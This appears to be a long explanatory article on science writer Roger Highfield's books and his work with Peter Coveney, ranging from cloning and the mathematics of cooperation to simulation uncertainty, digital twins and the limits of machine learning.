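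He had come to cloning through farming. *After Dolly*, according to Kirkus Reviews, follows him from agricultural college, where he was an undistinguished student, to freezing embryos and then to "pharming", adding genes to animals so that they produce useful drugs. By 2006 he mainly hoped to use cloning in human medicine. A doctor would put the nucleus of a patient's cell into an emptied human egg, grow the embryo for a few days and take stem cells from it. These can turn into any kind of tissue and would match the patient genetically. Researchers could also make cells from people with an inherited disease and watch how the disease develops.

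Wilmut strongly opposed cloning babies, according to the publisher's summary in CBHD's *After Dolly*. Part of the reason was that cloned animals often died in the womb or soon after birth, as described above. He also worried about how a family would treat a child who was a copy of someone else. But he allowed a possible exception for embryos carrying a serious hereditary disease. Scientists might one day take cells from such an embryo, correct the faulty gene and use a corrected nucleus to start a new embryo. The baby would be a clone of the original embryo with one gene changed, not a copy of any living person.

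Reviewers noticed that this ban is narrower than "no cloned babies". The reviewer in *Wilmut looks at human cloning in "After Dolly"*, on ScienceBlog, enjoyed the history but thought Wilmut's talk of designer babies came "perilously close to Brave New World". Nicol (2006), in *Cloning's Apologist*, similarly found the first two-thirds interesting before turning to the ethics. Wilmut's distinction makes sense, because his objection about family life applies to copies of people who already exist. But his objection about safety applies to both cases, and he could meet it only by waiting for better methods.

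The medical forecast was soon out of date. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes, and the following year two groups did the same with human cells. The method needs no eggs or embryos. In November 2007 Highfield reported in the Telegraph that Wilmut was giving up human cloning to work on it. Researchers got stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, but by then most laboratories had moved on. The account of how Dolly came about is still worth reading, but few people pursued the medical uses of cloning described in other chapters.

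### SuperCooperators

Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist at Harvard, works on why natural selection hasn't wiped out helpful behaviour. Suppose a cooperator gives up c units of reproductive success to give someone else b units, and a defector gives nothing. Let b = 3 and c = 1. When two cooperators meet, they gain 2 each, and when two defectors meet, they get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so cooperators die out if everyone meets at random.

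*SuperCooperators* is about five ways around this. Nowak had given each a simple condition in a 2006 article for the journal Science.

| Mechanism | Condition | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: help relatives | r > c/b, where r is relatedness | r above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity: help those who help you | w > c/b, where w is the chance of meeting again | w above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity: help those with a good name | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | q above 1/3 |
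| Network reciprocity: help your neighbours | b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection: cooperative groups outgrow others | b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups | n less than twice m |

Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so with these losses to the helper and gains to the recipient, kin selection favours helping a full brother but not a half-brother (1/4) or a cousin (1/8).

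In direct reciprocity, players might cooperate at first and then copy the other's last move. Two such players earn 2 each in every round. If the chance of another round is w, they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average and earn 2/(1 − w) each. A defector who meets one of them earns 3 in the first round and nothing after that. Cooperation therefore holds out against defectors if 2/(1 − w) is more than 3, which means w above 1/3, or more than one and a half rounds on average. With reputation, a defector gets the benefit only from people who haven't heard about them. If q is the chance that someone has heard, the defector earns 3(1 − q) on average against the cooperator's 2, so cooperators earn more once q passes 1/3.

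The last two conditions come from more specialised models. In the network model, individuals die at random and their neighbours compete to fill the gap, so cooperators do well if they form clusters. Cooperation can spread when each individual has two neighbours (k = 2), as in a ring. Three neighbours is exactly the threshold, and with four cooperation fails. In the group model, groups that reach their maximum size sometimes split and replace other groups. Ten groups could sustain cooperation with up to 19 members each.

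These results assume large populations or weak selection, and b and c are rarely clear-cut in real animals. But in 2014 David Rand, Nowak and two colleagues tested one of the odder predictions on people, by having volunteers play a cooperation game on fixed networks. As predicted, cooperation stayed high when b/c was greater than k and decayed when it wasn't. Earlier experiments had found no benefit from networks, perhaps because they hadn't met this condition.

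The controversy was over kin selection. In 2010 Nowak, the mathematician Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory, the framework behind the first row of the table. The theory counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, weighted by relatedness. Nowak and his colleagues said that it works only under restrictive assumptions, and that ordinary models of natural selection make it unnecessary. They also argued that close relatedness doesn't explain why ants and some bees have sterile workers.

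In March 2011, the month *SuperCooperators* appeared in the United States, Nature published a reply from 137 biologists. They said the contrast with ordinary natural selection was false, because inclusive fitness follows from the same population genetics and is just as general. They also pointed to its record of successful predictions, especially about sex ratios. In ants, females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. A worker therefore shares 3/4 of her genes by descent with a full sister but only 1/4 with a brother, so the theory predicts that workers will favour investing in sisters by three to one. A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters and should prefer an even split. Field studies have found many colonies where the ratios shift as the theory predicts.

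Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson answered that nobody doubted relatedness could matter. They objected to calculating inclusive fitness, which they considered unnecessary because it gave either the same answer as the standard method or no answer. They added that studies linking behaviour to relatedness seldom calculate inclusive fitness.

A small example shows why both sides could think they were right. Keep b = 3 and c = 1, and let r = 1/4, so that rb is 0.75 and the simple rule forbids cooperation. Now give two cooperators who meet an extra 0.5 each, because they work better together. If r is the chance that a partner is the same type by descent, and partners are otherwise random, the advantage of cooperating is

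rb − c + 0.5[r + (1 − r)p]

where p is the share of cooperators in the population. This is negative when cooperators are rare and positive once they pass one third. No fixed b and c in the simple rule can give that result, as Nowak would point out. The defenders would measure b and c as averages in the population as it stands. Their rule then gives the right answer at every value of p, but b and c change as the population does, so someone has to work out the full model first.

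Nowak has a fair point about the mathematics, but it doesn't show that relatedness was unimportant in the evolution of sterile workers, and the evidence on that question favours the critics. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues reconstructed the mating habits of the ancestors of eight groups of ants, bees and wasps with such workers. In all eight, the ancestral females mated with a single male, which makes the offspring as closely related as possible. Most biologists in the field still use inclusive fitness. The other four mechanisms in the book don't depend on the outcome of this argument.

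### The other books

Coveney also co-wrote *Frontiers of Complexity* and *Virtual You*, which belong with Highfield's work on computation. Highfield wrote *The Dance of Life* (2020) with the embryologist Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who describes her own research on how an embryo takes shape, much as the scientist does in *After Dolly*. He wrote *The Private Lives of Albert Einstein* (1993), which is about the man more than the physics, with the journalist Paul Carter. Highfield wrote three books alone. *The Physics of Christmas* (1998) came out in Britain as *Can Reindeer Fly?*. *The Science of Harry Potter* (2002) uses the novels to introduce real research, and *Stephen Hawking: Genius at Work* (2024) tells Hawking's story through the objects in his study. He also edited two books by the genome scientist Craig Venter, the autobiography *A Life Decoded* (2007) and *Life at the Speed of Light*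 (2013).

The Venter books are the main reason that biographies give different totals. Highfield has ten books without them and twelve with them. According to Hachette's author note, from his years as director of external affairs, he had "written or co-authored" eight, including *A Life Decoded*, Venter's autobiography. The other seven were his own, and the note either leaves out Venter's second book or predates it. Counting the Christmas book under both its titles adds one more.

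## How did he come to write about computation and AI, and what does he argue?

Highfield came to computing through Peter Coveney, his co-author on *The Arrow of Time*. Coveney now directs the Centre for Computational Science at University College London (UCL). Most of Highfield's published work on AI is either co-written with Coveney or reports Coveney's research.

### Frontiers of Complexity

Their second book, *Frontiers of Complexity* (1995), is about how large-scale order arises from many interacting parts, as in brains, cells and economies. The equations for such systems rarely have neat solutions, so scientists simulate the systems on computers, which became one of the book's main subjects. Two of its heroes are Alan Turing and John von Neumann, mathematicians who helped invent the computer and then took up problems from biology. Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine could carry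 out any calculation that follows step-by-step rules. In 1952 he proposed that two chemicals, reacting and spreading at different speeds, could produce patterns like an animal's spots. Von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine would need to use its instructions twice, once to build the new machine and once to copy them into it, which is roughly how a cell uses DNA.

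The book also covers neural networks and artificial life. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number, its weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training a network means adjusting the weights until its outputs match known examples. Artificial life researchers tried to make evolution happen inside a computer. In Tierra, a program written by the ecologist Tom Ray around 1990, strings of 80 instructions copied themselves with occasional errors. Parasites that nobody had designed soon appeared. These shorter strings had lost their copying instructions and survived by using their neighbours'.

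### Big data and big theory

In the 1990s Coveney trained a neural network to predict how long a cement slurry would take to thicken, using the infrared spectrum of the dry powder. The network became a commercial product, but it did not help him understand why some slurries thicken faster than others. *Big data need big theory too* (Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield, 2016), a much more sceptical paper, describes this work and argues against the claim that large datasets make theory unnecessary. Coveney and Highfield's co-author, Edward Dougherty, works on the statistics of genomics at Texas A&M University.

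They argued that machine learning fits curves to data, however elaborate the method. It can fill gaps between the examples in its data but is unreliable beyond them, and even filling gaps is dangerous if the system being modelled changes abruptly. They compared this to a golf course, where someone who measures the height of the ground at random points will learn the shape of the hills but probably miss the holes. The 18 holes together cover about a sixth of a square metre, and a course might cover 600,000 square metres, so even a million random measurements would have about a three in four chance of missing every hole. Drug design can pose the same problem, because a tiny change to a molecule can dramatically change its potency.

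They also warned about correlations that arise by chance. If a researcher measures 1,000 unrelated things in each of 100 patients and compares every pair, a test that is wrong once in a thousand times will produce about 500 false links among the 499,500 pairs. Theory helps by narrowing down which pairs to compare. Measuring more things per patient produces more false links, but adding patients makes each one weaker. With 100 patients, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to pass the test, and with 10,000 it must reach only about 0.033. The warning therefore applies best to genomics, where researchers often have far more measurements than patients.

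The three cited the discovery of the Higgs boson as a better model of research. Physicists found it in an enormous dataset because they knew from theory what to look for. The three wanted a substantial share of the money spent on collecting biological data to go instead towards finding the laws of biology.

Coveney and colleagues went too far when they wrote that evolutionary theory's explanations, being mostly after the fact, "do not count as science in the modern sense". The theory had successfully predicted sex ratios in ant colonies, and Highfield's own *SuperCooperators* was full of testable predictions.

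### When to trust a computer

The next papers dealt with simulations as well as machine learning. In *From digital hype to analogue reality* (2020), Coveney and Highfield accepted that AI could automate some diagnosis by recognising patterns, but objected to using it in place of explanation. They also worried about digital arithmetic. For almost any starting number between 0 and 1, repeatedly doubling it and dropping the whole-number part gives a sequence that never settles into a repeating pattern. But a standard 32-bit floating-point number holds only 24 binary digits, and each doubling moves them one place to the left. A number that starts between a half and one therefore runs out of digits after at most 24 steps, and the computer's answer is zero from then on.

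Coveney and two colleagues studied this problem in 2019. Doubling is an extreme case, because computers count in twos, but smaller errors of the same kind can affect other chaotic calculations. Coveney and Highfield would like to see a revival of analogue computers, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages. Their precision is also limited, since a voltage accurate to one part in a million carries only about 20 binary digits of information.

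Their practical answer is verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). Verification checks that the computer is solving the equations correctly. Validation checks that the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much the result could vary, given what isn't known exactly. In *How Science Works*, the 28 October issue of his newsletter, Highfield (2026) explained all three using CovidSim, the Imperial College London simulation that helped persuade the British government to order a lockdown in March 2020.

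CovidSim is a mechanistic model, which means it is built from an understanding of causes. It places virtual people in homes, schools and workplaces and applies rules for how the virus passes between them. Each parameter represents something real, such as how easily the infection spreads. A machine-learning model instead learns patterns from data, and its weights need not represent anything real.

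For the Royal Society, Coveney's team tested how much CovidSim's predictions depended on its parameters. They counted 940, a number that Neil Ferguson, who led the model's development, hadn't known. Many were left over from an earlier model of pandemic flu. With advice from Imperial, the team chose 60 to study. They couldn't test every combination, because trying just three values for each would take about 4 × 10²⁸ runs. Instead, they varied the parameters within plausible ranges over thousands of runs on a Polish supercomputer. Nineteen dominated the predictions, and three explained between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths, depending on the scenario. These three were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before a suspected case isolated.

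The result was useful because epidemiologists could measure those three things better. It also showed how misleading a single run can be. In one scenario, the average death toll across all the runs was almost double that of the run in Imperial's influential Report 9, and rare outcomes were five or six times higher. But the percentages depend on the ranges the team chose, and varying the parameters can't reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out. The team concluded in its 2021 study that uncertainty about the model's structure and the scenario mattered too.

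### Virtual You

*Virtual You* (2023) applies the same ideas to medicine. Coveney and Highfield describe an effort to build a digital twin of a person, a computer model of that person's body that doctors update with new data and use to predict how the body will behave. This would need detailed measurements of the patient, equations for how the body works and computers fast enough to solve them. Machine learning would help where the equations are missing or take too long to solve. The hardest part is linking models of different scales, from molecules to organs, because a drug acts on molecules but the doctor wants to know its effect on the heart.

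Parts of such a twin existed when the book appeared. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University were building models of individual patients' hearts from scans, to find the scarred tissue that disturbs the heartbeat and plan where to burn it away. In 2017 an Oxford team simulated the effects of 62 drugs on human heart cells and predicted which ones cause dangerous rhythms. The predictions were 89 per cent accurate, better than tests on rabbits. American regulators had accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of some animal tests since 2008. Each model was built for a narrow question about one organ or disease, and nobody had combined them into a working model of a whole person.

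That goal is a very long way off. Coveney and colleagues estimated in 2016 that describing a body at roughly atomic resolution would take 10³² bits, though much of this would be redundant. That is about 100 million times all the data the world now produces in a year. They expected virtual humans to take decades. The subtitle of *Virtual You* is more enthusiastic in tone: *How Building Your Digital Twin Will Revolutionize Medicine and Change Your Life*. The Royal Society's *David Attenborough Award and Lecture* (2026) notes that the Financial Times named *Virtual You* a book of the year.

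A twin's predictions are also hard to test. A meteorologist can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed, but a doctor who uses a twin to choose between two treatments gives the patient only one of them and never finds out whether the twin was right about the other. Doctors can check such models across many patients, but that gives an average, which is what the twin was supposed to improve on. The book's case is strongest for things doctors can measure repeatedly, such as blood sugar.

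### Error bars for neural networks

It is hard to do for a neural network what Coveney's team did for CovidSim. Coveney and Highfield (2025) complained in *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* that even if engineers find the weights behind most of the uncertainty, they have no way of knowing how to change them. The October newsletter nevertheless reports an attempt to put error bars on the predictions. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) start with a trained network and ask which other weights would have fitted the data nearly as well.

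1. They measure how sharply the network's error rises when the weights change. For a few combinations of weights, or "directions", it rises steeply, and for most it barely moves. A full table of these effects for a million weights would have a trillion entries, so they use a method that finds the steepest directions without writing it out.
2. They give each direction a plausible amount of variation, using the formula below.
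3. They draw many random sets of weights within those limits, run the network with each and see how far the answers spread. The spread gives the error bar.

The variance for direction j is

σⱼ² = 1/(βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

where λⱼ is the steepness, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data and β sets how heavily the data count. In the standard approach β grows with the number of data points. Going from 50 points to 1,000 can therefore cut the variance in the steepest directions by a factor of 20, which makes the error bars too narrow unless the researcher adds many more directions. Edeling and Coveney base β on the average error per data point instead, so it doesn't grow. They then add directions until 90 per cent error bars contain at least 90 per cent of a set of results held back from training.

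| Test | Weights | Directions needed, new scaling | Directions needed, standard scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave, 50 points | 2,701 | 2 | 31 |
| Noisy wave, 1,000 points | 2,701 | 2 | 43 |
| Strength of concrete | About 1 million | 3 | Still short of the target at 50 |

In the concrete network, 0.1 per cent of the weights accounted for about 95 per cent of the sensitivity, much as a few parameters had dominated CovidSim. But researchers cannot measure a weight in the real world the way they could measure the delay before a patient isolates.

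The third test was less encouraging. A network with 1.6 million weights writes molecules as strings of characters, and normally 8,692 of every 10,000 strings describe a valid molecule. When the researchers varied its weights in one, two and three directions using the new scaling, the number fell to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435. They present this as a test of sensitivity because they didn't expect to improve the network's probabilities, which were already fairly reliable.

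Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that the method describes uncertainty only around one trained set of weights, while a very different set might fit just as well. They leave fine-tuned language models to future work. The concrete test held back only 103 results, which the researchers used to choose the number of directions, so reaching 90 per cent on them is weaker evidence than reaching it on fresh data. They also didn't test the error bars on unfamiliar kinds of concrete, although unfamiliar data are what Coveney and Highfield worry about most.

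Highfield tells his readers that Coveney is "my co-author". He acknowledges that the method doesn't make AI generally trustworthy and that nobody has yet shown it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. The newsletter's subtitle, "AI can't tell you how wrong it might be", is too sweeping, because machine-learning weather models already produce ranges of forecasts with probabilities.

### Weather, quantum computers and misinformation

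Highfield also covers AI for the Science Museum. On its blog, he has reported on the use of AI and cloud computing by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and on a visit to the National Quantum Computing Centre, where lasers hold the atoms used for calculations. In September 2026, he asked how far to trust AI with weather forecasting, drawing on a new film about the D-Day forecast.

That April he had reported that a London university team had used quantum computers to improve AI and help design drugs. The team was probably Coveney's, since he and Highfield had described very similar work by his group in their 2025 article. In that work, a quantum circuit learns the statistical pattern of a chaotic system or a set of molecules, and the researchers feed the pattern into an ordinary AI model. Coveney and Highfield say this takes far fewer adjustable parameters, but they concede that quantum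 computing "remains in its infancy" and that the method is hard to scale to the huge chemical libraries used in drug discovery.

Highfield gave his lecture "The battle for reality", about AI's effect on the public, at the Royal Society on 22 April 2026, though some biographies date it to 2025, the year of the Attenborough award. The official summary says that the internet, social media and AI "weaponize our vulnerabilities" because human brains evolved for survival rather than objective truth. According to a viewer's blog post, *The Battle for Reality* (2026), Highfield demonstrated one such vulnerability with the sequence 2, 4, 8. People guess that each number is double the last and test the idea with 16, 32 and 64. The actual rule is only that the numbers increase, so 3, 5, 7 would also fit, but people seldom try it.

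AI makes this worse, he argued, because its makers optimise it for plausibility and engagement. He cited an invented disease that AI systems later treated as real, and error rates of up to 73 per cent in some summarising tasks. That figure matches a 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, who counted summaries that drew broader conclusions than the original papers. Overgeneralising is a real fault, but it is different from making things up, and the models they tested are now well out of date.

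Highfield's remedies were mostly about people. They included better stories and a game in which players create fake news to learn how to recognise it. He also wanted schools and museums to teach uncertainty and probability, and scientists to register their plans before seeing the results. In one comparison he cited, the share of studies reporting a benefit fell from 57 to 8 per cent after registration came in.

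He has written very little about AI safety or regulation. The 2025 article has one sentence on this, near the end, in which Coveney and Highfield call for "robust governance frameworks that ensure transparency, accountability, and safety". He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on whether AI could cause human extinction. In the same article, he and Coveney call the case for current AI as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any mental task) "unconvincing", which may be why he concentrates on systems that give wrong answers.

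### Does AI need theory?

Coveney and Highfield's alternative is "Big AI", which combines machine learning with scientific laws. Suppose a network has to learn the path of a thrown ball from a few blurred photographs. Ordinary training penalises it for missing the ball's position in the photographs. Physics-informed training, a simple version of Big AI, also penalises it whenever the predicted downward acceleration differs from 9.8 metres per second squared, which gives it some guidance between the photographs and after the last one. Coveney and Highfield admit that this needs well-understood equations, which economics, for instance, doesn't have.

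They have good evidence that networks can predict well without finding the underlying law. In a 2025 experiment that they cite, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers were wrong and implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The orbit data contained the information it needed, since acceleration is the second derivative of position. Another group altered proteins so that a drug should no longer bind to them, but several leading AI programs often still placed the drug in its original binding site. However, Vafa's model was trained on little except orbits, so the experiment doesn't show what a large general-purpose model could do.

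Weather forecasting fits their argument less well. They wrote in 2025 that AI "does not do as well as physics-based models", but that February the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had put an AI model into daily use, after finding that it beat the centre's physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20 per cent. The University of Cambridge's AI centre, ai@cam (2025), describes a system that goes further, turning raw observations into forecasts without a traditional numerical model. These developments contradict the 2016 paper, which had used weather forecasting as an example of theory beating data.

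AI can forecast the weather without physics equations, but so far it has depended on them in training. Developers usually train the models on decades of past weather that physics-based models have reconstructed from patchy observations. The models may also fail on weather more extreme than any in the record. When researchers removed the strongest hurricanes from one model's training data, it couldn't forecast a storm of that strength, though it did better when the data included similar storms from another ocean.

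The sceptics' broader predictions have fared worse. Coveney and Highfield wrote of a "wall" facing large language models and doubted that adding data and parameters would help much. The models have improved quickly since, partly because companies also changed how they train them and gave them more time to reason. Part of their case was weak from the start. They argue in the article that a network with more weights than there are 32-bit numbers must contain redundant ones, because many weights will share a value. But weights with the same value still connect different neurons, just as reusing 26 letters doesn't make a novel redundant. The journal version, *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* (2026), had a sympathetic editor in Sauro Succi, who has written similar critiques with Coveney.

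Mathematics is the strongest evidence against them. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and have since solved open research problems. In 2016 Coveney and colleagues repeated Dougherty's question of whether anyone believed data mining could produce general relativity. That question sounds less rhetorical now that AI can produce some of the theory itself. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing what the AI's weights mean. Experimental results take longer to check, and Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that AI agents struggle to learn from evidence and to recognise when an idea is obviously wrong.

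A speaker quoted in *ai for science at the royal society*, an account of a recent meeting, argued that researchers who can't interpret a model are doing engineering, not science. The distinction is reasonable, but it may not matter to a patient who needs a drug.

Coveney and Highfield are right that somebody has to check an AI system's predictions, but I think they are wrong to suggest that AI can't do important science until people build theory into it. An AI system needs less theory when people can easily test its answers. A chemist can make a proposed molecule and see whether it works. But a doctor choosing a treatment for one patient often can't try the alternative, so a model whose predictions come with an explanation and a reliable margin of error would be much more useful than one that is only right on average.
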